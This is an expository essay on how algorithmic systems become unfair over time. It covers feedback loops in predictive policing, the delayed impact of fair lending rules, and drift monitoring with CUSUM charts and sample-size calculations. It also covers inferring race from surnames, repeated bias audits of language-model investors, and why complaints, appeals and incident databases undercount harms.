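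*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, cites the news site The Markup's investigation of US cities that used predictive maps. Predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. This shows where the software directed attention, but the predictions alone cannot show whether the pattern came from biased records, real differences in crime or a feedback loop.

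The Los Angeles trial lasted less than a year in each division, and Jabri's main comparison covers about nine months. Neither measured how predictions changed as data from earlier patrols built up. The field evidence therefore supports two parts of the loop, that patrols follow predictions and that patrols change what gets recorded, better than it supports the claim that the loop kept reinforcing itself in real deployments.

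### Fair lending rules that lower credit scores

Decisions also change people's circumstances, so a rule that looks fair today can leave a group worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked this out for loans. They assumed that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. For someone with probability p of repaying, the expected change is

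75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Everyone it wants to lend to can therefore expect their score to rise. A bank that maximises profit may approve few people from a poorer group, but under these assumptions it does not lower that group's average score.

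Suppose the law now requires equal approval rates for two groups. In one group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 50% chance, and the others have less. The bank had been lending to the first 20, which raised the group's average score by 10.5 points. The other group is much larger, and the bank profitably approves 60% of it. Turning those customers away would be expensive, so the bank meets the requirement by raising approvals in the small group from 20 to 60. The 40 extra borrowers lose 37.5 points each on average, so the group's average score falls by 4.5 points.

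An auditor would find an impact ratio of exactly 1. The damage appears later, when members of the group apply again with lower scores.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they applied the model to 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the loss was ten times the profit, equal approval rates did not lower the average, because the bank was so cautious with everyone that matching its approval rates no longer required many risky loans. Equality of opportunity, which equalises approval rates only among borrowers who would repay, did not lower the average in either case. In other circumstances it can, and it can even lead the bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would if it maximised profit.

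These results do not show that fairness rules usually backfire, because the researchers chose the gains and losses in score, looked only one round ahead, and assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Someone who can't get a loan to repair the car they drive to work may be much worse off, but the model leaves out that harm. The researchers also show that if a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to do harm. In the lending example with 530 wrongly refused borrowers, equal approval rates would have helped.

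Their alternative is to choose the policy that most improves the group's scores for a given loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses a similar idea in a training method that limits the risk of choosing a model that breaks a fairness rule about later outcomes. The method needs records of how people fared after an earlier model's decisions. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes related methods that reweight such records to estimate what a new model would have caused. This reweighting again fails for people the old model never accepted.

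### When loops fade

A patrol that prevents crime counteracts the feedback loop. If a visible police car deters burglars, the box records fewer burglaries, its predicted risk falls and the patrol moves elsewhere. But if the patrol stops drivers, it adds traffic offences to the record, and software trained on those offences would send it back. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction. Accuracy is a poor guide here too, because preventing a predicted burglary makes the prediction look wrong.

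At a National Academies workshop, one speaker, Cummings, argued that the risks and benefits of predictive policing depend largely on how police respond to a prediction (proceedings published as *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025). The same map of predicted crime could lead to a parked patrol car or to a series of street searches, and searches add far more discovered offences to the next day's data.

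New arrivals can stop the departure loop. In the example of the service that picks one number, suppose users are twice as sensitive to bad service, so that only about 14% stay each round when the groups are balanced. Even though more users leave, a small imbalance now shrinks by about a third each round, because most users are newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups. This doesn't help the people who left, and new arrivals no longer correct the imbalance if a bad reputation keeps the badly served group from joining.

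### Random inspection

The most reliable way to break a search loop is to choose some inspections at random. In the urn model, an officer who went to a random neighbourhood each day would soon estimate both crime rates accurately, because the estimates would no longer affect where the officer went.

The benefits office could reserve 100 of its 1,000 monthly checks for claims drawn at random, 50 from each district, to get its only figures that aren't shaped by how the software selects claims. If the districts' true fraud rates were 5% and 10%, the office would need about 430 random checks in each district for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly nine months. If targeted checks find fraud in 15% of claims and random ones in about 7.5%, the office would detect seven or eight fewer cases a month.

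Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the patrols where they are and changes which crimes are recorded. If the software sends officers to A 90% of the time, it discards 90% of the crimes they discover there, and if it sends them to B 10% of the time, it discards 10% of those. This offsets the extra patrols in A, so the remaining records are in proportion to the true crime rates. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input this way in 300 simulated years, its predictions stayed around the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise.

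The correction works only if every area has some chance of a visit, because places that are never patrolled provide no data to reweight. PredPol's usual practice of sending officers to the highest-ranked boxes breaks that condition, so some random patrols would still be necessary. The correction also relies on officers detecting the same share of crime wherever they patrol. An officer who searches more people in one neighbourhood will find more drugs there, even if the neighbourhood was chosen at random. Checking for this requires a measure that does not depend on officers, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used.

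A company worried about departing users can similarly test its product on a random sample of the people it is meant for, including some who have left. In the speech recogniser example, the average error in a sample with the original mix of users would still be 6.5% after five rounds, while the company's own figure had fallen to 5.7%.

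## Why alerts miss slow changes in small groups

Even if an operator has good data on every group and compares the results before launch, the system can become unfair later, because patients, applicants and record-keeping change, and seldom in the same way for every group. Fairness drift is a change over time in how much a system's performance differs between groups. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, pointed out that hospitals had no agreed way to test for it and no guidance on when to pause a model because of it.

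Alerts work well when a change is sudden. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model that flags patients who may be at risk of suicide. In its first year, staff would typically have had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. Because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader range of patients, that number jumped to about 136 in February 2021, which would have triggered an alert at almost any threshold.

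The hospital's model for predicting readmissions was harder to judge. For two and a half years, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions went up and down without a trend. In the last year of data, it may have started to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean care had improved or the model's predictions were getting worse.

Ordinary alerts work like the control charts that factories have long used to monitor quality. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* notes that these charts use only the current data point. If an error rate rises slowly, no single week stands out from the one before.

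Resetting the baseline makes this worse. Suppose a system's error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points every week. The operator sets the alert one percentage point above the baseline, and every 13 weeks resets the baseline to the average error rate over those 13 weeks.

| End of | Error rate | Alert limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 5.65% | 6.00% |
| Quarter 2 | 6.30% | 6.35% |
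| Quarter 4 | 7.60% | 7.65% |
| Quarter 8 | 10.20% | 10.25% |

After two years, the error rate has doubled, but the alert has never fired. If the alert had kept its original baseline, it would have fired in week 21.

Operators have good reasons to reset baselines. A hospital that starts treating sicker patients will see more errors even if its model is as good as ever, and an alert that fires every week is useless. But operators can keep the launch figures as a second baseline and compare current error rates against both.

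Error rates in small groups also vary widely from week to week by chance. If a group accounts for 30 decisions a week and the error rate is 5%, the operator should expect one or two mistakes. Each mistake adds 3.3 points to that week's rate, so a 6% limit would trigger an alert at two mistakes but not at one. The operator has to set a much higher limit for the group or accept frequent false alarms.

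Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates measures of bias for each period and sends an alert only if the whole range of plausible values is outside the permitted range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026). This reduces false alarms but makes real problems in small groups hard to detect. With three mistakes in 30 decisions, the measured error rate is 10%, but the plausible range runs from about 3% to 26%. A rule of this kind with a 6% limit would not send an alert, because part of that range is below the limit.

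### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a figure has exceeded an acceptable level. For each period t it calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k)

where x is the latest figure, b is the highest acceptable value and k is a small allowance for random variation. An alert fires when the total S passes a limit h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good spell doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem.

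Narla used a CUSUM to monitor the gap between groups in how often a model gives a positive prediction. The acceptable gap and the alert limit were both 0.1, and the allowance was 0.01. The example below applies these settings to invented weekly figures.

| Week | Gap | Gap minus 0.11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
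| 4 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 (alert) |

An ordinary alert set at 0.16 would not have fired in any of these weeks.

The limit h determines how long the operator waits for an alert after a change and how many false alarms they get. The next table assumes that a weekly figure varies randomly around its average in a bell-shaped pattern, and that the average then rises by one standard deviation, the typical size of the random variation. The CUSUM limits are in standard deviations, and the allowance is half a standard deviation.

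| Monitor | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if one week is 3 standard deviations too high | 740 weeks | 44 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 930 weeks | 10 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 340 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 3 | 120 weeks | 6 weeks |

For a rise of this size, the CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects the change sooner than the single-week alert and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the limit to 3 shortens detection by about four weeks but makes false alarms almost eight times as frequent. An operator monitoring one figure might accept the resulting false alarm every 120 weeks, but an operator monitoring 50 groups would get one every two or three weeks.

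Hospitals have experimented with CUSUMs for years. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) built one to monitor how many newborns scored poorly on a standard health check. They used births from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for monitoring births in 2005, and designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a poor score. The designer has to choose that target size in advance, and Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that a bad choice can cause false alerts.

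A limit that suits one group may also be wrong for another. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) found that a hospital's results depend heavily on how many patients it treats and how common failures are to begin with, so they studied charts designed to give a chosen false-alarm probability for each hospital and measure. The same reasoning applies to groups. If a model approves half of all applicants and a group has 30 applicants a week, chance alone will push that group's weekly gap above 0.21 about once a year. With Narla's settings, one such week triggers the alert.

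The evidence that CUSUMs detect fairness drift is still thin. Narla tested the monitor on simulated changes, not on drift observed in a system in use. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM on gaps in error rates between groups of synthetic patients, across 16 medical prediction tasks. At their main setting, it gave 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. Failures depended far more on which random set of patients the simulation produced than on the disease. Roy and colleagues conclude that an alarm limit tuned on one set of patients doesn't carry over to another, a serious drawback for a vendor that wants to ship the same settings to every hospital.

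### Ten years of surgical predictions

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of fairness drift. It is based on records of 1,739,666 surgical cases, involving just over a million patients, at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. About 79% of cases involved white patients and 91% involved men.

The researchers trained three models on cases from 2013. Each predicted one outcome within 30 days of surgery: death, an unplanned return to hospital, or pneumonia. The models were based on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons that doctors and patients use when deciding about an operation. Race was not an input. The researchers then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients and women with men.

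The study ran two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, software monitored calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks matched what happened, across all patients together. When calibration got worse, the software sent an alert, and a second program chose the smallest adjustment that would help. Over the ten years, the second program adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Monitoring all patients together reflects current practice, in which hospitals maintain one model for everyone and judge it by its overall performance.

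The pneumonia model was initially 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and a gap opened and kept growing. Only about 2% of patients got pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the 98% who did not. The widening gap therefore mostly reflects false positives. The model wrongly flagged a growing share of patients without pneumonia, and that share grew faster among Black patients.

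The alerts did fire for this model, and the updates improved its performance for both groups but didn't close the gap between them. An operator looking at the overall figures would have seen a problem, then a recovery after the updates.

This is partly because the software could update risk scores only by applying a single formula to every patient's old score. Two patients with the same score before an update still had the same score afterwards, so the software could not correct a fault that affected only one group.

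Even a hospital that monitored calibration separately for each race could have missed the growing gap in false positives for most of the decade. The gap in calibration between Black and white patients was broadly stable, apart from an increase in 2023 for the pneumonia and readmission models.

Drift did not always increase unfairness. Of the three models, the readmission model lost the most accuracy overall, but it lost about the same amount for Black and white patients, so the gap between them stayed the same. Updating the model restored its overall accuracy but did not change the gap.

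Results for men and women were more mixed. All three models started out more accurate for women, who had fewer complications, and the difference grew without updates. Updating the models returned the difference almost to its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for mortality and had no clear effect for pneumonia.

The calibration gap between men and women in the pneumonia model narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. When the updates repaired the predictions, men benefited more and the gap stopped narrowing. A monitor that tracked only the gap would have shown the men's worsening predictions as progress and the repair as a setback, so monitors have to report each group's figures alongside the gap.

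Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They ran many tests without a formal correction for chance findings, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. The models were built for research, so no patient's treatment depended on them, and the study measured predictions rather than harm. It still shows that an alert-and-update system can work as designed while a gap between groups grows.

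Even this dataset was too small for the researchers to analyse Asian and Native American patients by quarter. It included 1,171 Native American cases in all of 2013.

### How many people a test needs

A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and use the same 5% significance threshold as the hiring tests.

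Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, 30 of them about a small group. Its error rate is 7% for that group and 5% for everyone else. The number of people needed from the small group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/m] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The two error rates are p₁ = 0.07 and p₂ = 0.05, and m is the number of other people for each member of the small group, here about 32. This gives

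n = 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.0015) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,300

At 30 people a week, that takes about 43 weeks. If only 40% of people state their group, the operator can use only 12 of those decisions a week, and the wait is about 108 weeks, or just over two years. The other 970 weekly decisions hardly reduce the uncertainty, which comes almost entirely from the small group.

Small gaps take far longer to detect because the formula squares the gap. Distinguishing a 6% error rate from 5% would take about 4,500 people, or nearly three years of data even if everyone stated their group. After one quarter, with 390 people, the operator could detect a difference only if the group's error rate were at least about 9%.

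A model can miss a disease only in patients who have it, so the sample size that matters for missed cases is the number of ill patients in the smaller group, as Roy and colleagues point out. If one patient in ten is ill and the 7% and 5% are rates of missed cases, the 43 weeks become more than eight years.

A CUSUM shortens the wait but doesn't remove it. For a group of 30 a week, a rise from 5% to 7% is about half a standard deviation. With false alarms as rare as in the first row of the table above, a CUSUM tuned to that rise would take roughly 29 weeks on average to detect it, compared with about 160 for the single-week alert. These figures are approximate because the bell-shaped pattern fits poorly when the expected number of mistakes is one or two a week.

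Testing the data more often also makes false alarms more likely. The calculation of 1,300 people assumes a single test at the end. If an operator instead repeats the test on the accumulated data every week for 43 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 30%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that avoid this. After each decision, the monitor gives a range for the gap between groups. The ranges narrow as decisions accumulate, but they stay wide enough that all of them, including future ones, contain the true value with a chosen probability. However, the method assumes that the system's behaviour stays the same, so it suits a system that was unfair from the start better than one that is slowly becoming unfair.

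Some groups may be too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how badly a system would have to treat a group of a given size before a test could detect it. If a system refuses half of all applicants, it could refuse all four members of a group and the result would still not be significant, because this would happen by chance one time in 16, which is more often than the usual 5% cutoff.

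A test that finds nothing is therefore easy to misread. Roy and colleagues note that a clean result can mean that there is no gap, that the auditor looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) warns of this in research on education software, where many studies use samples of university students and the portion set aside for testing rarely exceeds 2,000 records. The paper suggests combining data from several institutions. This makes small groups larger, but it can hide a problem that exists at only one institution, as with the pooled hiring figures.

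Auditors can also use software to find the group whose results have changed most, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes. This can detect a change in one group while overall performance is stable, and nobody has to name the group beforehand. The user has to set a minimum group size, so the software can't check very small groups.

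### When nobody recorded the group

These calculations assume that the operator knows who belongs to which group, but the law often prevents this. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, except for mortgages, where they must. The ban on asking is meant to hinder discrimination, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

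Many companies would also rather not store their customers' ethnicity or disabilities, because they would have to protect that information and a leak could do real damage. People may also refuse to answer because they suspect that the answer will count against them. If those who refuse are treated differently from those who answer, waiting for more answers will not correct the result. In healthcare, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls patients' own reports of their race the gold standard but notes that the available records are often imperfect and may contain someone else's judgment instead.

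Analysts fill the gap by inferring race from names and addresses. The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The denominator sums over every group, so the probabilities add up to 1.

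If a surname belongs equally often to Black and white people, and we ignore other groups, someone with that surname has a 50% probability of being Black. If the person's area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans, that probability rises to 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. Many analysts then assign each person to the most likely group and treat the guess as a fact.

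US regulators used this kind of inference in a series of car loan cases, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics doubted that it was reliable enough for decisions with such large legal and financial consequences. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and New York's guidance also allow the use of inferred race.

Xin and colleagues checked a version of the method that also uses first names against the records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% had described themselves as Black, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

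These mistakes mix the groups together. Suppose a system's true error rates are 7% for Black people and 5% for white people, and an auditor uses inferred labels with the same pattern of mistakes as in North Carolina. If we ignore other groups and assume the system's errors are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, the auditor would measure 6.5% for people labelled Black and 5.2% for people labelled white. The gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.3, and confirming it would take more than twice as many people.

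Labelling mistakes are not random, and they can also make a gap look larger. Xin and colleagues matched voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Based on the race voters had stated, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the estimate based on inferred race was $3.42.

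Geography accounts for much of this. The method is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and premiums vary by area. A Black voter in a mostly white area with low premiums is more likely to be placed in the white group, which exaggerates the difference. After adjusting for age, sex and local poverty, income and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74). Geography is unusually important in these data because every voter of the same age and sex in a postcode has the same premium. With individual prices, the distortion could be smaller or go the other way.

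Other studies found errors in both directions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) reports that the standard method generally underestimates disparities. Its correction reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration in North Carolina. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) explains why some estimates are too large, and shows that they also depend on how certain the analyst has to be before assigning someone to a group.

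*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that inferred group membership alone is generally not enough to determine the size of a disparity, however many records there are. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only report a range, as with the missing loan outcomes.

Outdated census figures can also distort monitoring over time. If a neighbourhood's population changes and the analyst is still using the old figures, the labels become less accurate. The measured gap can then change even though the system treats everyone as before.

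### Audit results that expire

Some audits avoid the problems of small groups and missing data by sending a model cases that are identical except for a name or label that suggests a group, as the triage study did with race. These audits show how the model responds to the name or label, but not what happens to real applicants. They are also quick to repeat, so they can show how long a result remains true.

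*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested language models acting as investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total to models from five providers.

Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts under the same dated model name. On average, it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. It also no longer favored founders with French names over those with white American names. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the results barely changed, which suggests that the differences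 over the year were more than random variation between runs.

The evidence is strong that the overall pattern changed, but weaker for any single bias. A joint test of nine effects gave a result that would occur by chance about one time in 200. But in the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample rather than the thousands of requests, none of the nine changes was significant on its own. Facchini did not record which model answered in 2025, and cannot say whether OpenAI changed the way it ran the model or replaced it.

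The direction of the main bias stayed the same. Every model favoured elite universities in every run of the original pitch. The study uses this bias as a large, measurable effect that can be tracked over time. Facchini does not claim that it is unfair, since a degree is not a protected characteristic and investors may have reasons to value it.

Replacing a model changed the results more. DeepSeek's 2025 model offered funded founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor offered them only €9,403 more, but the gap in funding rates between founders from elite universities and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have missed this and reported a large improvement.

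Customers may not find out that a model has changed. Facchini examined the documents of six companies and found that the notice they promised before withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and that no contract guaranteed a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their own policies stated six. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to a newer one and announced this in its changelog. New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period the six companies promised.

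Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and recording which model answered each request. This would catch the replacement of one model with another, but perhaps not subtler changes. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew by about a quarter in the five weeks between the last two audits, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini had run that model only twice, too few times to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation.

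## Why complaints and incident reports seldom reveal the pattern

When monitoring misses a harm, complaints can still reveal a pattern, but only if the people harmed know that an AI system played a part and that it treated them worse than it treated other people. They also need somewhere to complain, and enough time, money and energy to do it. Then somebody has to count their complaints together with similar ones.

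The losses at each step multiply. If half of the people who reach each of the five steps get past it, about one harm in 32 is counted. If members of one group get past each step only 40% of the time, about one in 98 of the harms to that group is counted. A modest disadvantage at every step therefore leaves the group with about a third as many recorded complaints per harm, and anyone who judges the system by its complaints will underestimate the harm to that group, relative to other people, by a factor of about three.

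### Job adverts that some people never see

When an employer pays Facebook to run a job advert, Facebook's software chooses which users see it. The campaign group Global Witness tested this by placing its own adverts and checking who saw them. Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads* reports that in the group's British experiment, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for a mechanic, and women 95% of those who saw one for a nursery nurse.

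Comparing the two adverts rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that men just used Facebook more, because then both adverts would have gone mostly to men. Facebook's explanation, in a statement that Global Witness published, was that it tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most. According to the AI Incident Database entry on the experiment, Facebook showed the adverts to the users it considered most likely to click.

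That rule can look like a success to everyone who has figures. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women who see an advert for a mechanic's job click on it. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women see it, the employer gets 150 clicks, 50 of them from women. If 9,600 men and 400 women see it, the employer gets 196 clicks, four of them from women. In the second case, the employer pays for the same number of views and gets 31% more clicks.

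A woman who would have applied doesn't know the job exists, so she has nothing to complain about. Even if she notices that she rarely sees adverts for mechanics, she can't tell whether men see more of them. Global Witness could tell because it placed the adverts.

The group got similar results in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by the Texas station KVIA. Its findings led Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and Fondation des Femmes in France to file a total of four complaints. AlgorithmWatch and academic researchers had also found skewed delivery of job adverts in France, Germany, Switzerland and the US.

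In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner. The Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains that the institute accepted the Global Witness research as enough to presume indirect discrimination, and that Meta failed to rebut this presumption. Discrimination is indirect when a rule that doesn't mention sex, such as showing adverts to people likely to click on them, still puts one sex at a disadvantage.

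The French equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, similarly found on 10 October 2025 that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender, which amounts to indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take steps to make job adverts non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

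The experiments are good evidence that Facebook's software skewed who saw these adverts. They don't show how many women missed a job they would have wanted, or how often ordinary employers' adverts follow the same pattern. Complaints couldn't provide those figures either, since both cases depended on an organisation choosing to investigate.

Complaints can be a poor guide even when people recognise discrimination. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2024* (2025), which covers discrimination in general rather than AI, describes a rise in the discrimination people in France report, particularly over origin and religion. Over the same period, the institution received fewer discrimination complaints.

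### Refusals that few patients appeal

Patients whose health insurer refuses a treatment are in a better position than the women who never saw the advert, because they know about the decision and they or their doctor can appeal. The best recent figures on how many do so come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. These figures cover all refusals, because the insurers' data don't show which ones involved AI.

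*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that the insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions.

About 380,000 of 470,000 appeals succeeded, and nobody appealed another 3.6 million refusals. We can't infer from these figures that four-fifths of the unappealed refusals were also mistakes, because doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, and KFF points out that some requests fail the first time only because a document is missing.

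This is the selective labels problem again, since the result of an appeal is known only for people who appeal. The share of all refusals that would have been reversed on appeal could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed refusal would have been upheld, to 98%, if none would have been. If insurers would have reversed just one in five of the unappealed refusals, that would add about 725,000 reversals, nearly twice the number that actually occurred.

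An insurer could easily find the same data reassuring, because dividing successful appeals by all refusals gives about 9%, which looks like a low error rate.

The number of appeals is also a bad guide to where the problems are. In 2024, the share of refusals that were appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, KFF's figures show that patients and providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment, a category that includes powered wheelchairs and artificial legs, but won 63.9% of those appeals. That works out to about 52 successful appeals per 1,000 ambulance refusals and ten per 1,000 equipment refusals. A regulator who counted successful appeals would investigate the ambulance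 refusals first, although the equipment refusals were more likely to be overturned on appeal.

Insurers now have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed, but not how many appeals they received. An insurer that publishes a success rate of 0% may therefore have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first of these disclosures, for 2025, from the largest insurers. In Medicare Advantage, 67% of appeals succeeded. This rate isn't directly comparable with the higher one for 2024, because it covers only six insurers and only non-urgent requests.

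The success rate also depends on how the appeal process works. It was 47% in plans run by private insurers for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but this doesn't happen in the other two types of plan. Federal inspectors have suggested that this automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine their own refusals more carefully. So a high success rate can be a sign of a better appeal process as well as of worse decisions.

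A successful appeal gets one patient treated but does little to expose a pattern. Insurers don't have to publish appeal results by type of service or give the reasons for reversals, so a system's wrongful refusals of one kind of therapy could be overturned again and again without anyone outside the company noticing. Officials can also dismiss what people tell them, as they did with parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

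Regulators have proposed making insurers publish the number of appeals as well as the percentages. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to disclose how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI. That would separate the AI refusals from the rest, but it wouldn't show which unappealed refusals were wrong.

### Incidents with a date and a victim

Public incident databases are meant to provide the count that individual complaints can't. In mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a monitor run by the OECD held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news stories. Volunteers submit most of the AI Incident Database's material, while the OECD monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news service.

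*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters a harm has to pass through before it appears in an AI incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who makes it public, and the story has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident.

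A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is easily reported because it has a date, a victim and a regulator to investigate it. A chatbot's shocking answer can also be reported if it goes viral and the company has to respond. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these cases with a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

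The postcode example is hypothetical, and this account rests more on how the databases work than on a count of the harms they miss. Such a count would be hard to make because it requires a list of harms from another source. Official reporting won't provide one soon, since the EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms and few other places require reports at all.

The number of entries in an incident database does not measure harm, because one entry can describe a single event or a widespread problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failing to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The increase was sixfold in entries but more than five-thousandfold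 in estimated cases. Neither figure shows whether chatbots became more dangerous, because both also rise when more people use chatbots or when journalists take more interest in them.

Databases can overcount prominent events while missing less publicized ones. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a follow-up story published a month later can count as a new incident.

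Complaints do sometimes work. In Bajaj's dataset of August 2026, 19 of the 36 public incidents came to light without an alert, and complaints were one of the ways this happened. But the incidents come from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and the press, and 81% of them were of high or critical severity. A second person checked Bajaj's labels for the type of failure in 20 incidents, but not the labels for how people discovered the problem. Because the dataset includes only incidents that became public, it can't show how many harms were never revealed by an alert, audit or complaint.

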